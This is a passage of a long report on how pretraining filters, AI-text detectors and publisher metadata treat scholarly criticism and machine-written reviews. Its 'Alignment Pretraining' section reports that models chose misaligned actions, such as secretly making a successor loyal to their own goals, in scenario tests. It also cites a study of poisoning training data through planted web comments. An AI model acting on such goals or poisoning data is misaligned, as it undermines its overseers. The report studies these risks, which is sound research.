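According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), the classifier in the last row was trained to tell chosen reference texts, labelled high quality, from ordinary web pages, labelled low quality. What counts as quality therefore depends on the reference texts. For GPT-3, OpenAI used books, Wikipedia and a collection of web pages, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). The survey warns that such collections are unlikely to contain every kind of good text. Letters to journals may well be missing.

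*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reports that its reconstruction of the GPT-3 filter sorted 91.7% of test texts correctly. This measures how well the filter recognises which collection a text came from, so a false statement written in the style of an encyclopedia could still score highly.

Another widely used filter, FineWeb-Edu, rates how educational a page is. Its developers had Meta's Llama 3 70B score pages from 0 to 5, then trained a much smaller model to predict those scores, because running the larger model on the whole web would cost too much. JoyAI-LLM Flash's score for factual accuracy is likewise only a model's estimate.

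Some developers add a toxicity filter. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested one that scores text for insults, threats and profanity. These scores don't measure whether a criticism is correct, so the filter could remove a valid criticism because of its angry wording and would keep a mistaken one that is polite.

### The same content in a better style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style alone affects a filter's decision. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu and two similar filters.

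All three filters gave the rewritten pages higher average scores. FineWeb-Edu's average rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two averages rose by about 0.4 points. At the usual threshold of 3, between 5% and 7% of pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the filter. The rewriting model may have changed some of the content despite its instructions, so these figures are approximate.

Part of the error seems to come from Llama, the large model that supplied the original scores. People who rated 100 of the pages by the same criteria scored them 0.77 points lower on average than Llama did. Rewriting had changed these pages' scores a great deal, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

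The small models behind these filters can also process only 512 tokens at a time, about a page of text. If a filter scores only the opening of a long review, a mistake on the third page doesn't affect the score.

Chatbots write tidy, neutral prose by default, so machine-written criticism may get the same advantage as the rewritten pages. The DCLM filter could favour it more directly. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes the filter's reference texts as mostly conversations with GPT-4, so a machine wrote much of what the filter learned to recognise as good.

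Research on search engines suggests that a model's training data can affect whether it ranks human-written or machine-written text higher. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) studied models that rank passages by relevance. One of them ranked human-written passages well above machine-written ones after training on a human-written collection, but ranked machine-written passages higher after training on a machine-written version of the same collection. Ranking search results is a different task from filtering, and nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on a quality filter.

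In 2020, machine authorship was a useful sign of a bad page. *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* ran detectors of machine-written text on half a billion web pages and found that they picked out poor translations, essay mills and search-engine spam. That worked while machines wrote badly, but a fluent machine-written letter with an invented reference has none of those faults.

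### Academic writing or a comment section?

A filter also favours some kinds of page over others. Wettig and colleagues sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats, such as news articles and tutorials, then used two filters to select the best 30 billion tokens. Overall, each filter kept about 15% of the text. The shares they report for each format before and after filtering imply very different rates of survival:

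| Format | Kept by FineWeb-Edu | Kept by the DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 54% | 27% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8% | 22% |
| User reviews, such as those on Yelp | 2% | 9% |

None of the 24 formats is for peer reviews or letters to journals. A letter in a journal's usual layout would probably count as academic writing, while an OpenReview page, with several reviews and replies under one paper, might count as a comment section. If FineWeb-Edu's filter kept each at the usual rate for its format, it would be about seven times as likely to keep the letter, regardless of which was more accurate.

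These are averages over all topics, and filters may keep comments about science more often than comments about football. FineWeb-Edu kept a much larger share of science pages than of pages in general.

### How comments on web pages fare

The best measurements of what happens to criticism-like text come from a security study, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether hostile comments on public websites could end up in training data, and to find out they also had to measure what happens to ordinary comments.

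They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl by Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then extracted the text with the tool used for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. When they replaced the comments on these pages with text of their own, 71.9% of it survived extraction. Finally, they applied Dolma 3's rules, its language filter and its quality classifier, and 7.2% of the ordinary comments that had reached this stage survived. Multiplying the three gives the share of all crawled pages that contribute comments to the corpus:

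0.034 × 0.719 × 0.072 ≈ 0.0018, or 0.18%

That share is small, but in a crawl the size of October 2026's, with 2.16 billion pages, it would come to almost four million pages. Planted comments survived at a rate of a similar order of magnitude, so the filters did little to separate them from the rest.

Graf and colleagues explain that filters generally judge a whole document and don't distinguish an article from the comments below it. A filter therefore keeps a mistaken comment under a well-written article and removes a correct one under a messy article. When two readers of the same article disagree about the eleven patients, the filter either keeps both comments or removes both.

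Web comments are probably a rough stand-in for scholarly criticism. Most are shorter and more casual than a peer review, and many journals publish letters as PDFs, which go through different software. Common Crawl also misses any reviews that a site loads by script, because it saves the page before scripts run. Graf and colleagues tested only the Dolma 3 pipeline, and other pipelines could keep far more or far fewer comments. The 0.18% shouldn't be read as an estimate for letters or reviews.

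### Does a large model need filters at all?

If filters judge criticism so poorly, a developer might consider dropping them. Mohri and colleagues found that this can work for text in general, with enough computing power.

Their data came from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, all of Common Crawl before 2023. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. The main comparison used the smallest sample. They trained some models on the text left by each of the five filters and others on the whole sample. They repeated the same text many times in training to find the best result each dataset could give, however much training that took.

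Small models did better with filtered text. But once a model had at least 330 million parameters and had trained for long enough, it did better with the unfiltered sample than with text from any of the five filters.

Unfiltered text did better partly because filtering left so little to train on. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of the smallest sample, so those models trained on the same text over and over. With larger samples, unfiltered text still did better, but only after longer training. For a billion-parameter model, it overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample and about ten passes through the 10-billion-token sample.

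Mohri and colleagues project that, for the full pool, unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, so they still expect filters to help when computing power is limited.

Mohri and colleagues also added deliberate junk, including extra web pages with the words of each page shuffled. Large models coped surprisingly well with the shuffled pages, and most mixtures containing them eventually gave better results than the original sample alone. The researchers suggest that even a shuffled sentence about France and Paris shows that the two words belong together.

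Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about criticism. First, the data end before 2023 and contain very little machine-written text. Mohri and colleagues say it is unclear whether more such text would do harm. Second, their main measure is how well a model predicts the next token in three general collections of text, and a model can do that well without learning which criticisms are justified.

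### Is mistaken criticism an exception?

As an exception to their result, Mohri and colleagues expect harm from false text that looks just like good text. Their example is a corpus that repeatedly gives Copenhagen as the capital of France. Those sentences change which word is likely to follow "The capital of France is" in the corpus, whereas random letters don't.

Machine-written criticism can have the same effect. Suppose a corpus includes ten letters about the drug trial. Three are by people who added up the table and complain about the eleven patients. The other seven are by chatbots and wrongly complain that the trial had no control group. All ten contain the words "The main problem with this trial is".

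If nothing earlier in the letters distinguishes the true complaint from the false one, the model gets its lowest average penalty, about 0.61, by giving the true complaint a probability of 30% and the false one 70%. Giving the true complaint 90% would raise the penalty to 1.64. Training would therefore push the model away from the right answer, and extra parameters wouldn't help, because the 30% and 70% probabilities correctly predict what the letters contain.

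A larger model could help if the letters did differ. Mohri and colleagues suggest that big models can absorb bad data because they handle it separately from good data. Similarly, a model might learn that letters in a chatbot's style tend to be complaints about control groups, while those in a physician's style tend to be about the table. It could then write either kind, depending on the prompt. This protection would weaken as machine-written text became harder to tell from human text, and it would fail if a person had rewritten a chatbot's mistake.

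Mohri and colleagues argue that actively false text is rare in Common Crawl. They searched for pages related to exam questions and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Astronomy questions had an average of 2.03 supporting pages and 0.14 contradicting ones. Ratios were similar for other subjects.

That is reassuring for textbook facts, which many pages repeat. But a flaw in a single paper may get only one or two correct mentions, so a few fluent but mistaken letters would outnumber them.

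Fluent criticism that makes a specific false claim seems to fall under the exception. Correct machine-written criticism doesn't, since it adds true statements about papers that may have few other critics. Vague criticism, such as a request for more experiments, is in between. It states few falsehoods, but training on it makes the model more likely to make the same vague criticisms of other papers. These are inferences from the exception, since Mohri and colleagues didn't test criticism.

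### Removing a whole kind of text

A developer could also leave criticism out of pretraining. Nobody appears to have tried this, but in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) left out another kind of text to test whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly.

Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, they used a list of terms to remove text about AI, including science fiction about evil machines. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with more of the remaining text. They trained two other models on all the original text plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the data. In one set, an AI behaved well in a difficult situation, and in the other it behaved badly.

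Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any further training to make it safe.

| Training data | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 45% | 40% |
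| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the good examples, the AI considers the harmful action before rejecting it. The filtered text contained hardly any such choices.

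The parallel for criticism would be a review that raises an objection, checks it against the paper, and then confirms or withdraws it. Adding such reviews might improve a model more than deleting bad ones. But the parallel is loose, because choosing between two described actions mostly tests a model's inclinations, whereas finding a double-counted patient also takes skill. Training was also too expensive for Tice and colleagues to repeat their runs and see how much the results vary by chance.

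After later training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one, even though the filter had removed almost a tenth of the data. Criticism is a far smaller part of the web, so a developer who removed it could easily damage a model's ability to criticise without seeing anything unusual in such scores.

### Cleaning a corpus with detectors

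A developer could try to remove only machine-written criticism and keep the rest. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) shows how much machine-written text there is and how hard it is to find.

One study looked for websites on which machines wrote most of the prose. Because a detector often misjudges a single page, the researchers ran one on 15 pages from each site and combined the scores. The share of mostly machine-written sites rose from 2.0% among Common Crawl sites that first appeared in the sample in late 2022 to 20.9% among those that first appeared in early 2026.

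Existing quality rules evidently don't filter out machine-written text. Before running the detector, He and Govindan discarded every page that failed the rules for Dolma, an earlier version of the Olmo corpus, so all the machine-written pages they counted had passed those rules.

Combining several pages from each site made the method much more accurate. In tests on sites of known origin, it wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites and missed 1.5% of machine-written ones. With only one page per site, it wrongly flagged 0.70% and missed 15.2%. The wrongly flagged sites included one that hosts the Bible, probably because detectors tend to misclassify memorised text as machine-written.

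Sites such as OpenReview mix human and machine authors. At ICLR 2026, about a fifth of reviews were fully machine-written, and a filter that judges whole sites would keep all of those reviews. The developer therefore has to judge each review separately, which loses most of the accuracy gained by judging whole sites. Short letters are even harder to judge, because detectors do worse on short text. He and Govindan ignored pages with fewer than 200 tokens for this reason, and a letter of 175 words is only slightly longer than that.

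The detector also failed on the newest models. He and Govindan built test sites with models released in 2026, and the detector missed every site written by GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and several others. A corpus cleaned with this detector would therefore lose reviews by older chatbots and keep those by newer ones. The remaining reviews may be better, since newer models find far more of the errors that researchers plant in papers, but the newer models' mistakes would stay in the corpus too.

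Pangram, the commercial detector used on the ICLR reviews, did much better, correctly classifying all 1,320 pages in a small test that included pages from a recent AI website builder. He and Govindan rejected it for their survey because checking 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for their own method. The price matters less for criticism because there is so little of it. At the same rate per page, screening all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026 would cost about $5,000.

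### What a detector would throw away

An example with invented numbers shows what is lost by removing text because of who wrote it. The example corpus contains 1,000 criticisms. People wrote 600, of which 70% are correct, and machines wrote 400, of which 50% are correct. One filter detects authorship, catching 90% of the machine-written criticisms and wrongly flagging 5% of the human ones. A second filter ignores authorship and checks each criticism against the paper, rejecting 60% of the mistaken criticisms and 10% of the correct ones.

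| What the developer keeps | Criticisms left | Correct ones left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 620 | 62% |
| Whatever the detector doesn't flag | 610 | 419 | 69% |
| Whatever the checker accepts | 710 | 558 | 79% |

The detector raises the share of criticisms that are correct by seven percentage points, but it discards 201 of the 620 correct ones. The mediocre checker does better on both counts. If machine-written criticisms were correct as often as human-written ones, the detector would discard 39% of the correct criticisms without raising the share.

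Detectors often flag polished or translated text, so the human criticisms they wrongly flag would come disproportionately from reviewers who don't write in their first language, and a corpus could lose much of what those reviewers noticed.

Detectors may still be useful, because training on machine-written reviews makes a model more repetitive. Removing some of these reviews could preserve rare objections even if the share of correct criticisms stayed the same. A developer could also give flagged reviews less weight in training instead of deleting them. No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on scholarly criticism filtered with a detector, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

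The simplest way to avoid machine-written criticism is to use only text from before 2023. This needs no detector and discards no real criticism from those years, but the training data will include no criticism of later papers.

### Filtering criticism separately

Some developers already filter technical text separately because ordinary filters removed too much of it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the standard rules would have deleted 80% to 88% of the text on its web pages about science, programming and mathematics. The developers therefore sorted pages by subject, then filtered each group differently. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which technical pages skip the rules and go straight to a classifier.

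The same approach could work for criticism. A pipeline could separate reviews and letters from other text, then apply a filter designed for them. Graf and colleagues suggest something like this for web comments, with software that recognises a page's comment section and filters it separately from the article.

The closest existing example of a filter for scholarly criticism comes from *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers. Its questions are based on reviewers' comments and authors' replies, but it excludes replies about spelling or the colours in a figure, replies that depend on material outside the paper, and promises such as "We will add a limitations section".

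Unlike general quality filters, these criteria depend on what an exchange contains. But they select for questions that a model can answer from the paper, and a filter for training data would need different criteria. Suppose a reviewer reports the eleven patients and the authors reply that they will correct the count in the final version. RPC-Bench's rules could remove this exchange as an empty promise, even though the authors have confirmed that the reviewer was right.

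## Which records show where a criticism came from, and can models use them?

Publishers' records usually show which paper a criticism is about and when the criticism appeared, and sometimes who wrote it. But none of the main scholarly standards has a field for the critic's use of AI, and hardly any records identify the exact claim in dispute. Labels that show where a text came from can make training more efficient, though no published experiment appears to have tested them on scientific criticism.

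### A record for two disputes about birdsong

In the earlier example, a reader complains that a drug trial's table counts eleven patients twice. A useful record of that complaint would give its author, its date and any use of AI. It would identify the exact claim in dispute, because the reader could be right about the table while the trial's conclusion still holds. It would also include the evidence, the authors' reply, the outcome, and who checked the complaint.

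Two real disputes show what such a record looks like. In 2017 the biologist Donald Kroodsma challenged the "performance hypothesis" about birdsong. The hypothesis starts from a graph of birds' trill rate against the range of frequencies they cover. Songs near the graph's upper limit are supposedly the hardest to sing, so singing one would show that a male is of high quality. *Bird fight! (Kroodsma vs. Podos)* (2017), a blog post, quotes Kroodsma's conclusion that the studies presented as confirming the hypothesis don't support it. He argued that neighboring males copy each other's songs, so a song mostly reflects the local dialect. Jeffrey Podos published a reply.

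The second dispute began in March 2024, when Nature published a study of how sexual selection may shape the songs of male zebra finches. Retraction Watch's *Critics of birdsong study fight to be named in Nature’s retraction* (2026) describes what followed. Martin Bulla, an ornithologist in Prague, and two colleagues sent Nature a comment on the study's statistics and design. Nature rejected the comment, and the study's authors later retracted the paper.

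| Field | Kroodsma's criticism | Bulla's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Donald Kroodsma | Martin Bulla, Remya Sankar and Wolfgang Forstmeier |
| Use of AI | No declaration, but it predates ChatGPT by five years | Unknown |
| Date | 2017 | Submitted in August 2024 |
| Claim in dispute | Harder songs show that a male is of higher quality | The study's findings on sexual selection and song |
| Evidence | A review of the studies said to confirm the claim | Calculations that one pair of test songs was reliable 59% of the time and another 79% |
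| Reply | Podos defended the hypothesis | An author says the critics prompted his team to check the song pairs |
| Outcome | Continued disagreement | Comment rejected; paper retracted in April 2026 |
| Who checked it | Unknown | Nature's referees, in two rounds, and the study's authors, who put the reliability at 35% and 75% |

Accounts differ on what led to the retraction in the second dispute. Todd Roberts, the study's corresponding author, credits the critics with prompting the check. Henry Gee, a senior editor at Nature, told Bulla that the reason for the retraction was "[s]omething else entirely". The notice attributes the retraction to further analysis by the authors and doesn't mention the critics. A good record would therefore also identify the source of each entry.

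A model trained on the paper and the notice could learn that the authors retracted the paper, but not that outside researchers had questioned the same song pairs more than a year and a half earlier. It would also miss their broader objections, including their claim that the study did not account for random noise in small datasets. Those objections may not all be right, since Nature's referees accepted some points and had reservations about others. But Kate Snyder and Nicole Creanza, who wrote a commentary Nature published with the study, also thought the notice should have covered wider problems with the methods.

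Nature's publisher, Springer Nature, has turned down at least one other request of this kind. In Times Higher Education's *Data sleuths’ work is thankless. They must get credit for retractions*, a researcher says he asked the publisher to name his team in a retraction notice that their analysis had prompted, and an editor there refused.

### What publishers record

Crossref, a non-profit, registers DOIs for publishers and keeps a public record of each registered work. Publishers can also register referee reports, editors' decisions, authors' replies and comments from readers, but few do. Crossref's *Stats Page* (2026) listed 1,078,760 peer reviews on July 25, 2026, about 0.6% of its 186 million records.

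Crossref's *Peer reviews markup guide* requires a title, a year and the DOI of the reviewed paper. Most other fields are optional, including the reviewer's name, competing interests and recommendation. The guide's example is a review of a trial of a psoriasis ointment. Its record lists Wilson Liao as the reviewer, August 19, 2016 as the date, a recommendation to accept the paper, and no competing interests. The record links to the review but doesn't include what he thought of the trial's methods.

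The required link also points to the whole paper, so a record for the complaint about the eleven patients would show which trial it concerned, but not which table. If the authors replied, the publisher could register the reply too, but the guide doesn't require a link from the reply to the complaint.

For retractions, the best source is the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref bought in September 2023. It held 43,000 retractions at the time, while publishers had registered just under 14,000 with Crossref. By mid-2026 it held more than 66,000, according to Retraction Watch. Crossref's documentation page, *Retraction Watch*, lists 20 fields, including the DOIs and dates of both the paper and its retraction, and a reason from a fixed list. The only author field is for the people who wrote the retracted paper, so Bulla could appear in the free-text notes or a linked news story, but not in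 a separate field.

Crossref now delivers these retractions together with those that publishers report, and marks the source of each. The same retraction can appear twice, once from the publisher and once from Retraction Watch. A developer who counted the two records as independent confirmations would make much the same mistake as the models that gave a social media post more weight when it appeared twice.

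NISO, an American standards organization, has tried to make retraction records more consistent. Its *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) recommends that publishers put "RETRACTED:" before a retracted paper's title, stamp the PDF, and link the paper and the notice in both directions. The colon keeps a program from mistaking a dental paper on "Retracted Teeth" for a retracted one. The recommendations are voluntary, and a NISO standing committee has maintained them since 2025.

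The recommendations list 20 fields for a retraction notice. Eight are essential, but the reason for the retraction and the notice's author are only recommended, partly because the law may limit what a publisher can reveal about misconduct. NISO warns that people and machines may take a missing tag to mean there was no problem. A missing AI label could be misread in the same way. If only honest reviewers filled it in, a developer who treated every blank as "no AI" would mislabel the reviews by people who hid their use of AI.

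Many publishers store articles in JATS, a format that marks each part of an article with machine-readable tags. NISO's recommendations use existing JATS tags to identify a document as a retraction notice, link the notice to the retracted paper, and link the paper to the notice. A program can therefore connect the two files without interpreting a sentence. JATS has a standard place for the links, but NISO puts the reason for a retraction in a custom field, whose wording can differ between publishers.

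An ordinary citation shows only that one paper refers to another. Unlike the other standards, CiTO, a vocabulary for describing citations, lets an author or editor add that the citing paper supports, disputes, refutes, corrects or retracts the cited one, or replies to it. These labels would distinguish Kroodsma's paper from the studies he criticized. But a CiTO link normally connects two whole papers, and someone has to choose the label, so "refutes" may mean only that the critic believes the refutation succeeded.

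ORCID gives each researcher a permanent number, which distinguishes people who share a name. Crossref's *Get involved with Peer Review Week 2020* explains that a review registered with its author's number can appear automatically in that person's ORCID record, with permission. This would make it easier to find a letter writer who suddenly published on 58 topics. But an ORCID number identifies the person who takes responsibility for a review, and that person may have used a chatbot to write it.

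| Information | Crossref peer-review record | Retraction Watch database | NISO fields for a retraction notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Optional; can be anonymous | No field | No field |
| Critic's use of AI | No field | No field | No field |
| Date | Year required | Date of retraction | Date of notice |
| Disputed claim | Link to the whole paper | Link to the whole paper | Link to the whole paper |
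| Evidence | Only in the review itself | Reason from a fixed list | Reason recommended |
| Reply | Separate record possible | No field | No field |
| Outcome | Recommendation optional | Retraction, correction, expression of concern or reinstatement | Retraction or expression of concern |
| Who checked the criticism | No field | No field | No field |

Changes in 2026 have not filled the main gaps. Crossref's *Schema 5.5 now available* announces a new version of the format in which publishers submit records. The new version lets one contributor have several roles, such as analyzing data and editing the text. It also adds a category for blog posts, which could help because critics often publish on blogs. None of the announced additions covers AI. *Metadata for research integrity* (Amdekar, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 kinds of information that matter for judging whether research is trustworthy.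 The list includes peer review but has no separate entry for AI use.

### Marks that a machine wrote the text

AI companies could mark their models' output so that nobody has to rely on the user's honesty. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include technology and media companies, publishes a standard for this. A camera or program attaches a cryptographically signed record to a file, showing who made the file and with what tool. If someone changes the file later, the signature no longer matches.

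Attaching a signed record to a file suits photographs and videos, which people usually share as files. A reviewer who uses a chatbot typically copies a few paragraphs into a form on the conference's website, without the signed record. Even an intact signature would only confirm where the review came from, and it would be just as valid if the review misread a table in the paper.

A text watermark has a better chance of surviving copying because it consists of the words themselves. In one common design, the model uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide its vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", before it chooses each token. It then slightly favors green tokens. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. In ordinary text about half the tokens will be green by chance, so the evidence for a watermark is

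z = (green tokens − *T*/2) ÷ (√*T*/2)

where *T* is the number of tokens and *z* is the distance from the expected number in standard deviations. Suppose 70% of the tokens in a text are green. With 200 tokens, about the length of a short letter, *z* is 5.7, which would happen by chance in roughly 1 of 100 million human texts. With only 50 tokens, *z* is 2.8, and about 1 human text in 300 would reach it.

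Google has used a text watermark called SynthID in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. But a reviewer can choose a model without a watermark, or run an open model and turn the watermark off. Asking a second chatbot to reword the review replaces many of the tokens and weakens the watermark. Like AI-text detectors, watermarks also have trouble with reviews in which a chatbot only translated or polished the reviewer's own points.

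### What developers disclose about training data

Laws in Europe and California now require developers to describe their training data, but in much less detail than is needed to show where a single criticism came from.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission released a template for the summary in July 2025, and the requirement has applied to new models since August of that year. Developers list their main datasets and the web domains from which they collected the most text, generally the top 10%. If the list included the domain of OpenReview or BMJ, a reader could tell that the model had probably trained on scientific criticism, but not which reviews it had trained on or how many of them a machine had written.

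California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires a high-level summary of the training datasets, including their sources and when the developer collected them. Both laws also cover synthetic data, but mainly text that developers generate on purpose. A chatbot's review that a crawler picks up from a conference website would probably count as ordinary web data.

These summaries could still help outside researchers. For example, the collection dates would show whether a model's training data came from before or after machine-written reviews became common. But a developer who wanted to treat good and bad criticism differently would need labels on the individual texts.

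### How the labels get lost

A journal may store a letter with a tagged link to the trial it criticizes, but a crawler normally downloads the public web page or PDF, and text extraction removes the tags. The model then has to judge where a text came from mostly by its style, as *The SMeL Test* points out, and chatbots imitate formal scholarly style very well.

Labels in the visible text are more likely to survive extraction. NISO's rule about titles helps in practice because a program that keeps the title also keeps the word "RETRACTED:". Models usually detect that label when it is in their input, but they often miss a stamp across the pages of a PDF.

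Copies are harder to fix. NISO asks publishers to consider alerting preprint servers and university archives when they retract a paper, but acknowledges that a publisher may not know where all the copies are. Later papers also repeat retracted claims without mentioning the retraction. Bakker (2025), in *NISO’s Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, says about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction. If a model's training data includes 20 papers that cite a retracted study, on average one of them would mention the retraction.

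AI use often goes unrecorded because the record depends on what the author declares. The physician in Qatar seldom declared it. The ICML 2026 reviewers who admitted breaking the ban on AI did so in an anonymous survey, and they would have had good reason to leave a signed declaration blank.

A developer could restore some of what extraction removes. If a letter contains a DOI, a program can look it up in Crossref's free database and attach the date, the link to the criticized paper and any retraction. Common Crawl also stores the web address of every page, so a developer can keep it with the text. But BMJ's rapid responses have no DOI, and the domain openreview.net doesn't show whether a person or a chatbot wrote a review.

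### Training a model with labels

Suppose a developer did manage to keep the labels. In metadata conditioning, the model trains on documents that each carry a label of their source. The penalty for each token changes from

−ln *p*(token | earlier text)

to

−ln *p*(token | label, earlier text).

Labels could lower the model's average penalty on the ten letters about the drug trial, of which three are correct and seven are wrong. Without labels, the lowest possible average was 0.61. If the three correct letters carry a "checked" label and the others an "unchecked" one, the model can predict each complaint with certainty, and the lowest average penalty falls to zero. If one of the seven wrong letters also carries the "checked" label, the model should give the correct complaint a probability of 75% after that label, and the lowest average penalty is about 0.22.

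The model learns both complaints with or without the label. The label lets it distinguish them, so a user can ask for text that follows "checked". If the user gives no label and the model has also trained on unlabeled letters in the same proportions, it is again more likely to produce the wrong complaint.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues made an early attempt to train models to name their sources. They gave every document in a pretraining corpus its own identifier, then fine-tuned the model on questions about some of the documents, with answers that included the right identifier. They then tested whether the model could also name the source of facts from documents that had appeared only in pretraining. A user could ask such a model which letter a complaint about a trial came from and look up the letter's record,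 though the identifier wouldn't show whether the letter was right.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested labels on a more realistic scale. For the first 90% of training, they put the domain of each page's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. They did not train the model to predict the added domains.

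They trained models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and the labels helped at every size. These are the main results for the model with 1.6 billion parameters, which the researchers tested without addresses:

| Labels in training | Training text (tokens) | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| None | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| Domain, left out at the end | 160 billion | 56.7 |
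| Domain throughout | 160 billion | 50.3 |
| Random code for each domain, left out at the end | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| Only the ending, such as "org", left out at the end | 160 billion | 56.2 |

With the labels, the model needed a third less text to reach the same average score. The labels raised the average score by one point, but scores on three of the ten tests fell. Gao and colleagues could run each condition only once, though chance variation appeared small in a separate check. The tests covered general knowledge and common-sense reasoning, so they don't show whether a model became better at judging disputed claims.

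A random code such as "7dsjuj3a" worked as well as a website's real domain, even though it reveals nothing about the site's reputation. The model apparently benefits from learning which documents belong together. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may then work out which groups are useful, or it may simply organize the text better without judging any group's quality. The difference matters for criticism because only a model that judges the groups would learn to prefer checked criticism without being told to.

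Labels also gave users some control. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses in front of common-sense questions and gave the model no example answers. The model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Adding an invented address suited to each test, such as "factquizmaster.com", raised the average over the ten tests from 56.7 to 57.2, but made almost no difference to a model trained without labels.

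### Which labels help

Later experiments at first gave conflicting results about which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion tokens without them. Scores for educational quality and labels for topic and format did not speed up training. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found that topics worked about as well as addresses.

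The amount of detail in the labels probably explains the difference. Gao and colleagues had a language model write a specific topic for each page, such as "technology leader biography", whereas the later study used broad categories. *Beyond URLs* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that detailed labels sped up training and coarse ones did not, and that even a quality score helped if it was detailed enough. Combining the web address with such a score sped up early learning but brought no lasting extra gain.

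If this also holds for criticism, a "human" or "machine" label may do little, because it would divide all reviews into two groups. A label that included the journal, the kind of criticism and the type of check might work better, and Crossref's records already contain some of this information. But these studies measured how quickly a model improved on general tests. Even if a two-way label didn't speed up that improvement, it could still help a model tell checked criticism from unchecked, as the unreliable tag did in the experiments with aliases.

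Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages produced by formal rules, which made it possible to measure exactly what a model had inferred about each text. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short passage, because they had learned to rely on the label and had less practice using the text itself. An unlabeled 175-word letter is such a passage, but it's uncertain how far results from artificial languages apply to real ones.

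None of these studies labeled peer reviews or letters, or tested whether labels helped a model recognize a justified criticism.

### Knowing a source is bad and using it anyway

A label could also help after training, when a chatbot reads several sources before it answers. *The SMeL Test* examines this with invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. The researchers generated documents in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and showed each with a matching web address. They told the models to ignore untrustworthy documents.

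The test had three parts. In the first, only an unreliable document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to decline. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document gave slightly different numbers. In the third, the model wrote a factual summary from one document of each kind. The table shows how often three models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction and any reliable document was in the style of Britannica.

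| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer from fan fiction alone | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| Choose Britannica's number over fan fiction's | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Leave fan fiction out of a summary | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

The models could generally identify the better source. In one case, Gemini rated a Reuters article as more trustworthy than one from an unknown source but still did not choose between them. In another, its early reasoning included a warning to be careful with a fan fiction story, but its summary included a grant program from that story. Models that reason before they answer did better overall. Larger models were often no better than smaller ones in the same family.

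The first task is closest to scientific criticism, because published critiques are so rare. If the only letter about a trial comes from a dubious source, a model has no better criticism to prefer, and on this evidence it will usually repeat the letter even when it can see the label. That isn't always a mistake, since the only critic may be right, but the models didn't take into account that they had been told to distrust the source.

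All the models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The second task was also easier than it would be in practice because the styles were so different. With real news articles about the same events, GPT-4o failed 28.8% of the time and Gemini failed 24.0% of the time, in Gemini's case mostly by answering "I don't know". Two reviews of the same paper would be even more alike than those articles.

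### Forged labels, prestige and anonymous critics

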